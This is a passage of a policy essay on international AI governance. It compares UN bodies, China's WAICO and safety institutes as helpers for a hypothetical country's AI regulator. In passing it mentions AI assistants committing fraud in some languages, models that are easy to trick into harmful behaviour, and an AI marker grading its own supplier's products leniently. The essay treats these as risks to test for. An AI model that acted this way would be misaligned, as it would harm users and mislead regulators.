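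The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and campaigners, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither the panel nor the dialogue can lead to binding rules, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. An official from Maravia could use the dialogue to describe what her regulator lacks, and might happen to meet a provider there, but the dialogue was not set up to track her request until somebody fulfils it.

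### China's new organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total reached 38 by 12 August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, of which 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. No G7 or EU country has joined. Kenya is the only signatory that also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

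The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian website Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement taking effect and the Russian government's decree accepting it, and may have confused the two.

According to Magliveras, the organisation is supposed to match supply with demand among its members, build AI capacity, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source work, and cooperate with the UN and other bodies. Its purposes include addressing AI risks together and promoting safe and secure AI, for civilian uses only. The listed functions do not include testing models or checking on developers, though a government could presumably ask for help with either through the matching service.

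Each council member has one vote, so much smaller countries could outvote China. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision.

But votes are only one kind of influence. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Sytnik (2026) notes that the organisation has no permanent body of independent experts to advise the council. Besides annual fees from members, the organisation can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. The agreement does not limit any one donor's share or require a public list of donors. If China supplied most of the money, the trainers and the models, an equal vote would give Maravia little control over what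 it was offered.

China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, new centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could be valuable, especially the weather warnings, but they would help countries use AI rather than meet safety obligations. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly repackages what China was already doing with individual countries. WAICO's members have since held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

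| Body | What it can do | Who belongs | Money | How much concerns safety obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund and matching service | Pay for basic AI capacity and match gifts with needs | Open to all, poorest countries first | $3 billion target, voluntary | Very little so far |
| UN Scientific Panel | Summarise evidence | 40 experts | Depends on UN and voluntary support | Some, but no help with compliance |
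| UN Global Dialogue | Let governments and others exchange views | All UN members | No grants to countries | Some discussion |
| WAICO | Match supply and demand, train people, coordinate standards | 38 signatories | Members' fees, donations and project income | A stated purpose, but no testing function |

### What makes a helper legitimate

A helper is legitimate if the people it affects have good reasons to accept its role. One reason is consent, which means that a government agreed to the arrangement. Another is representation, which means that the countries affected have a say in what the helper does. Expertise and results are easier to recognise, because they mean that the helper knows how to do the work and has succeeded at it before. A helper may also be impartial, which means that it would give the same advice whichever country or company stood to gain. A helper can be strong on one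 of these and weak on another.

| Source of legitimacy | United Nations | WAICO | Network of AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Countries can refuse the help | Countries choose to join | Members choose to join, and others can refuse the tools |
| Representation | Nearly every state has a vote in the Assembly, but donors may dominate a fund | One vote each, with no G7 or EU member | Ten members and no vote for outsiders |
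| Expertise in testing frontier models | Little of its own | Little yet, though China could lend some | The strongest of the three |
| Impartiality | Fairly good, depending on the donors | Doubtful when the model is Chinese | Doubtful when the model is American |
| Results on safety | Unproven | Unproven | Joint tests, guides and free software |

How much these matter depends on whether a body writes rules or only offers help. If Singapore offers Maravia an evaluator and Maravia can say no, consent and expertise are probably enough. But Maravia would have a good claim to a seat if the same group of countries decided which AI products it could import. Much of the argument about the UN is about who should write the rules, and a government can decide whose help it wants before that argument is settled.

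The case for giving the UN control over both is that AI will affect everyone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at WAICO's launch that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Magliveras also thinks that AI needs global regulation and that this should have been the UN's job, though he is scathing about how the UN has handled it. The UN is suited to providing assistance because it has offices in many poor countries and no models to sell, but it would have to borrow almost all the expertise, and agreement among 193 governments is slow.

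Small groups of experts can move faster, and they can discuss a dangerous test without showing it to every government. But members tend to test what worries them. A group without a Maravian speaker could spend years on biological weapons and never learn that an assistant carries out more scams in Maravian than in English. Inviting outsiders to propose tests would take few resources and would not require the institutes to share any secrets.

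The United States objects to any UN governance of AI. Its delegate told the Assembly that the Scientific Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. Part of the American case is reasonable. American companies build many of the leading models, so they would bear most of the cost of rules adopted by states with no developers, and some of those states would like to use AI rules to control what their citizens can say. The objection is much weaker against a panel that can only publish reports, or a fund that pays for training. Washington is also willing to discuss AI risks when it can choose the partner. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that it agreed in September to a dialogue with China.

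Sytnik gives the best argument for a Chinese-led organisation, which is that the UN has universal legitimacy and can bring 193 states together to agree on principles, but it has no chips, cloud computing or models to hand out, and China does. She also says that WAICO still has to prove it belongs to all its members. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, fears that WAICO will make state control of information look like normal international practice, because an organisation that trains officials and sets standards gradually shapes what they regard as good governance. His worry applies to other trainers, including American and European ones, but it is more serious when the trainer's government censors its own citizens.

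Some governments don't want to choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June and then signed up to WAICO. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could be excluded from the alliance. If the draft became policy, Maravia might turn down a good Chinese trainer to protect its supply of American chips, and outsiders could mistake the refusal for a lack of interest in safety.

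### What aid research says about legitimacy

People who favour the UN or WAICO often assume that help works better when the recipient sees the helper as legitimate. Economists have studied related questions about foreign aid for decades. They mostly measured economic growth or whether a project met its goals, so their findings apply to AI regulators only by analogy.

The evidence is fairly encouraging on ownership, meaning that the recipient wants the work done and controls how it is done. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examined World Bank loans that required economic reforms. Conditions in the borrowing country, such as whether its government was elected and how stable its politics were, predicted fairly well which reforms succeeded. The effort the Bank put into preparing and supervising a loan did not predict success,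 after adjusting for the extra effort that difficult cases attract. Isham, Narayan and Pritchett (1995) studied 121 rural water projects and found that those in which users took part did better.

Both studies support letting Maravia's staff choose and run their own tests. They are weaker evidence for choosing a legitimate helper, because ownership concerns the recipient rather than the helper. Many poorer countries resent that the World Bank gives its richest members the most votes, yet while some of its reform loans failed, others succeeded. If a government wants its inspectors to learn, they can learn from an institution the government dislikes.

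Tied aid, which the recipient has to spend on the donor's own companies, has a more direct cost. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has long cited estimates that tying raises the price of a project by 15 to 30 percent. If a donor gave Maravia $300,000 a year for two evaluators and insisted on its own, about $39,000 to $69,000 of each year's grant would go on the higher price. The loss could be smaller in AI testing, because so few countries have experienced evaluators and Maravia might have hired the donor's anyway. But Maravia could easily buy translation, marking and computing elsewhere.

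Donors' interests also affect who gets help. Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, found that colonial history and political alliances explained the direction of aid better than the recipients' needs or policies did. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that when countries took a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, which made their votes more valuable, American aid to them rose by 59 percent and UN aid by 8 percent. Most of the UN increase came through UNICEF, over which the United States has had a lot of influence. Giving aid through the UN therefore reduces the influence of politics but doesn't remove it.

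Aid given for such reasons may also achieve less. Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2018) found that aid had a smaller effect on growth if donors had committed it while the recipient sat on the Council. But aid can still help the recipient when the donor has its own interests in giving it, as China does. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Aid, China, and Growth*, found that Chinese development projects raised growth in the countries that received them.

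Training a regulator is less like building a road, because the donor can profit from what the regulator fails to learn. A Chinese trainer might teach Maravia's staff to test every model except Chinese ones, and an American trainer might do the same with American models. The research therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Legitimacy probably makes governments more willing to ask for help and admit what they lack, which matters a great deal when they would otherwise hide it. Whether the help works depends more on the recipient's commitment, the terms of the help, and the quality of the experts. The ozone fund's board, which gives donors and recipients equal weight, is attractive mainly because it improves those terms.

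### Access to AI in exchange for safety duties

Another view is that poorer countries will accept duties about severe AI risks only if they get access to AI in return. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries joined. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The reasoning is simple. Let C be what a duty costs a country, S the benefit to that country of being safer, and A the value of the access it receives. The country gains from accepting if

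A + S > C

Suppose Maravia's regulator costs $400,000 a year and saves its citizens $150,000 in fraud. Without help, the country loses $250,000 a year by accepting the duty. A donor could make up the difference with 125,000 chip-hours at $2 each, which is about 14 advanced chips running all year. Much of the benefit of Maravia's work may also go to foreigners, for instance if it stops a careless developer from moving there to avoid European rules. S leaves that benefit out, but it is a good reason for other countries to pay.

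Governments show signs of thinking this way. At WAICO's first meeting, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models and attacked technological restrictions, according to the Tehran Times. The UN's plans are almost entirely about access. But nobody has offered these governments a precise trade, so we don't know which duties they would refuse without one. Resolution 1540 imposed its duties without such a trade, and most states reported on them, though many did little else.

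The bargain has practical problems too. Anyone can already download capable open-weight models, so access to models is worth less than it was, and computing power and skilled people are worth more. Governments also don't own most of the models they would be promising access to. Blablová mentions rapid changes in American policy, including short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. Maravia would be unwise to accept a permanent duty in exchange for access that could end next year.

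Ho and colleagues warned that more access can also mean more risk, so part of the computing power should go to the regulator first. If Maravia gets 14 chips, it could reserve two for testing whatever the other 12 run. The donor could send the rest in stages as the regulator's staff pass practical tests. It should not threaten to cut off hospitals that come to rely on the chips, since their patients are not responsible for the regulator's failure.

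### Help that comes with a supplier

Free help can be expensive to leave. The United Nations suggests that companies provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talented staff. Suppose a supplier gives Maravia's regulator testing software worth $100,000 a year for three years. By then the staff have written all their tests for it, and moving them to another product would cost $250,000. A competitor also charges $100,000 a year. Over the next five years, the first supplier can charge up to

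$100,000 + ($250,000 ÷ 5) = $150,000

a year before Maravia saves money by leaving. In the worst case Maravia pays $250,000 more than it would have with free choice, but it has already received $300,000 worth of software. It comes out $50,000 ahead, so lock-in can still be a fair deal.

The bigger problem for a regulator is the risk to its judgement, which the sums don't measure. If the company also supplies the model that marks the tests, that model may mark the company's products leniently, by design or because it shares their blind spots. Maravia could then have a testing team that runs many tests and never finds a fault in its main supplier's products.

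Standards can spread in the same way. Blablová expects China's norms to spread more through its infrastructure and models than through official documents. Sytnik observes that China writes its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes around the world. SESEC, which tracks Chinese standards for European organisations, sees it as an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice.

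Defenders of Chinese help reply that American companies lock in their customers more. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, describes leading American models as closed platforms that charge high prices, while Chinese companies publish weights that anyone can run and adapt. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with China break down. This is an advantage, but Maravia could still depend on Chinese trainers, updates or chips, and a model it is free to keep may still be unsafe. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into harmful behaviour than comparable Western ones. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged developers to test these models more rigorously, which its members have good reason to request because they will be using the models.

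Common standards can also be useful wherever they come from. Maravia gains if its neighbours use the same incident form, even if a Chinese committee wrote it. The danger is greatest for standards that decide which models pass. A regulator can limit that danger by keeping its tests in a format that other software can read, using markers from two rival suppliers, and paying a native speaker to check a sample. A second automatic marker would have added little to the $55,200 bill for testing the phone company's assistant.

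### Reaching governments and reaching firms

The UN's universal membership gives it an advantage in dealing with governments. It can invite Iran, Israel, Kenya and the United States to the same meeting, and a small country can ask it for help without joining anyone's alliance. But companies have much of what a regulator needs, and only a few governments, not the UN, can order a developer to open an unreleased model, explain an incident or lend a biologist.

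WAICO may do better with Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek would find it hard to refuse if Beijing asked them to let other members test a model before release. The agreement does not appear to require such testing, and it would not give Maravia access to American models. The American and British institutes and the AI Office, whose job is to protect the European market, are better placed to deal with Western developers.

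Firms can also need help, but the UN's plans treat them mainly as donors. The one exception is that grants could reduce the risk for private investors in local AI businesses. That may be good for development, but if one of those businesses grew into another Tarnwell, the fund would have helped create a developer with no biologist. The fund could prevent this cheaply by making it a condition that large training runs include a budget for safety testing.

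A sensible division of work would be for the UN, or another body that most governments trust, to receive requests and find out what is missing, and for institutes and companies with access to models to do the testing. If Maravia wanted to know whether an unreleased model commits fraud in Maravian, its staff could write the tasks, and the AI Office or the British institute could run them and return the scores. Maravia would still have to trust whoever ran the tasks, but it could keep them from the developer, who would not have to trust Maravia with the model.

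Not every country should get every kind of help. A course on reporting incidents can be open to all, but a hostile government could learn something useful from a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons. Britain would probably refuse to share such a test with Iran, whatever the UN recommended. A universal service should publish which kinds of help are open to everyone and which depend on the provider's consent. Otherwise, a government that is turned down will reasonably suspect that the promise of equal access was never serious.

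Maravia has no such difficulty with the fraud test. It can accept Singapore's evaluator, send two other employees on a Chinese course, and ask each pair to check the other's tests of both a Chinese and an American model for mistakes.
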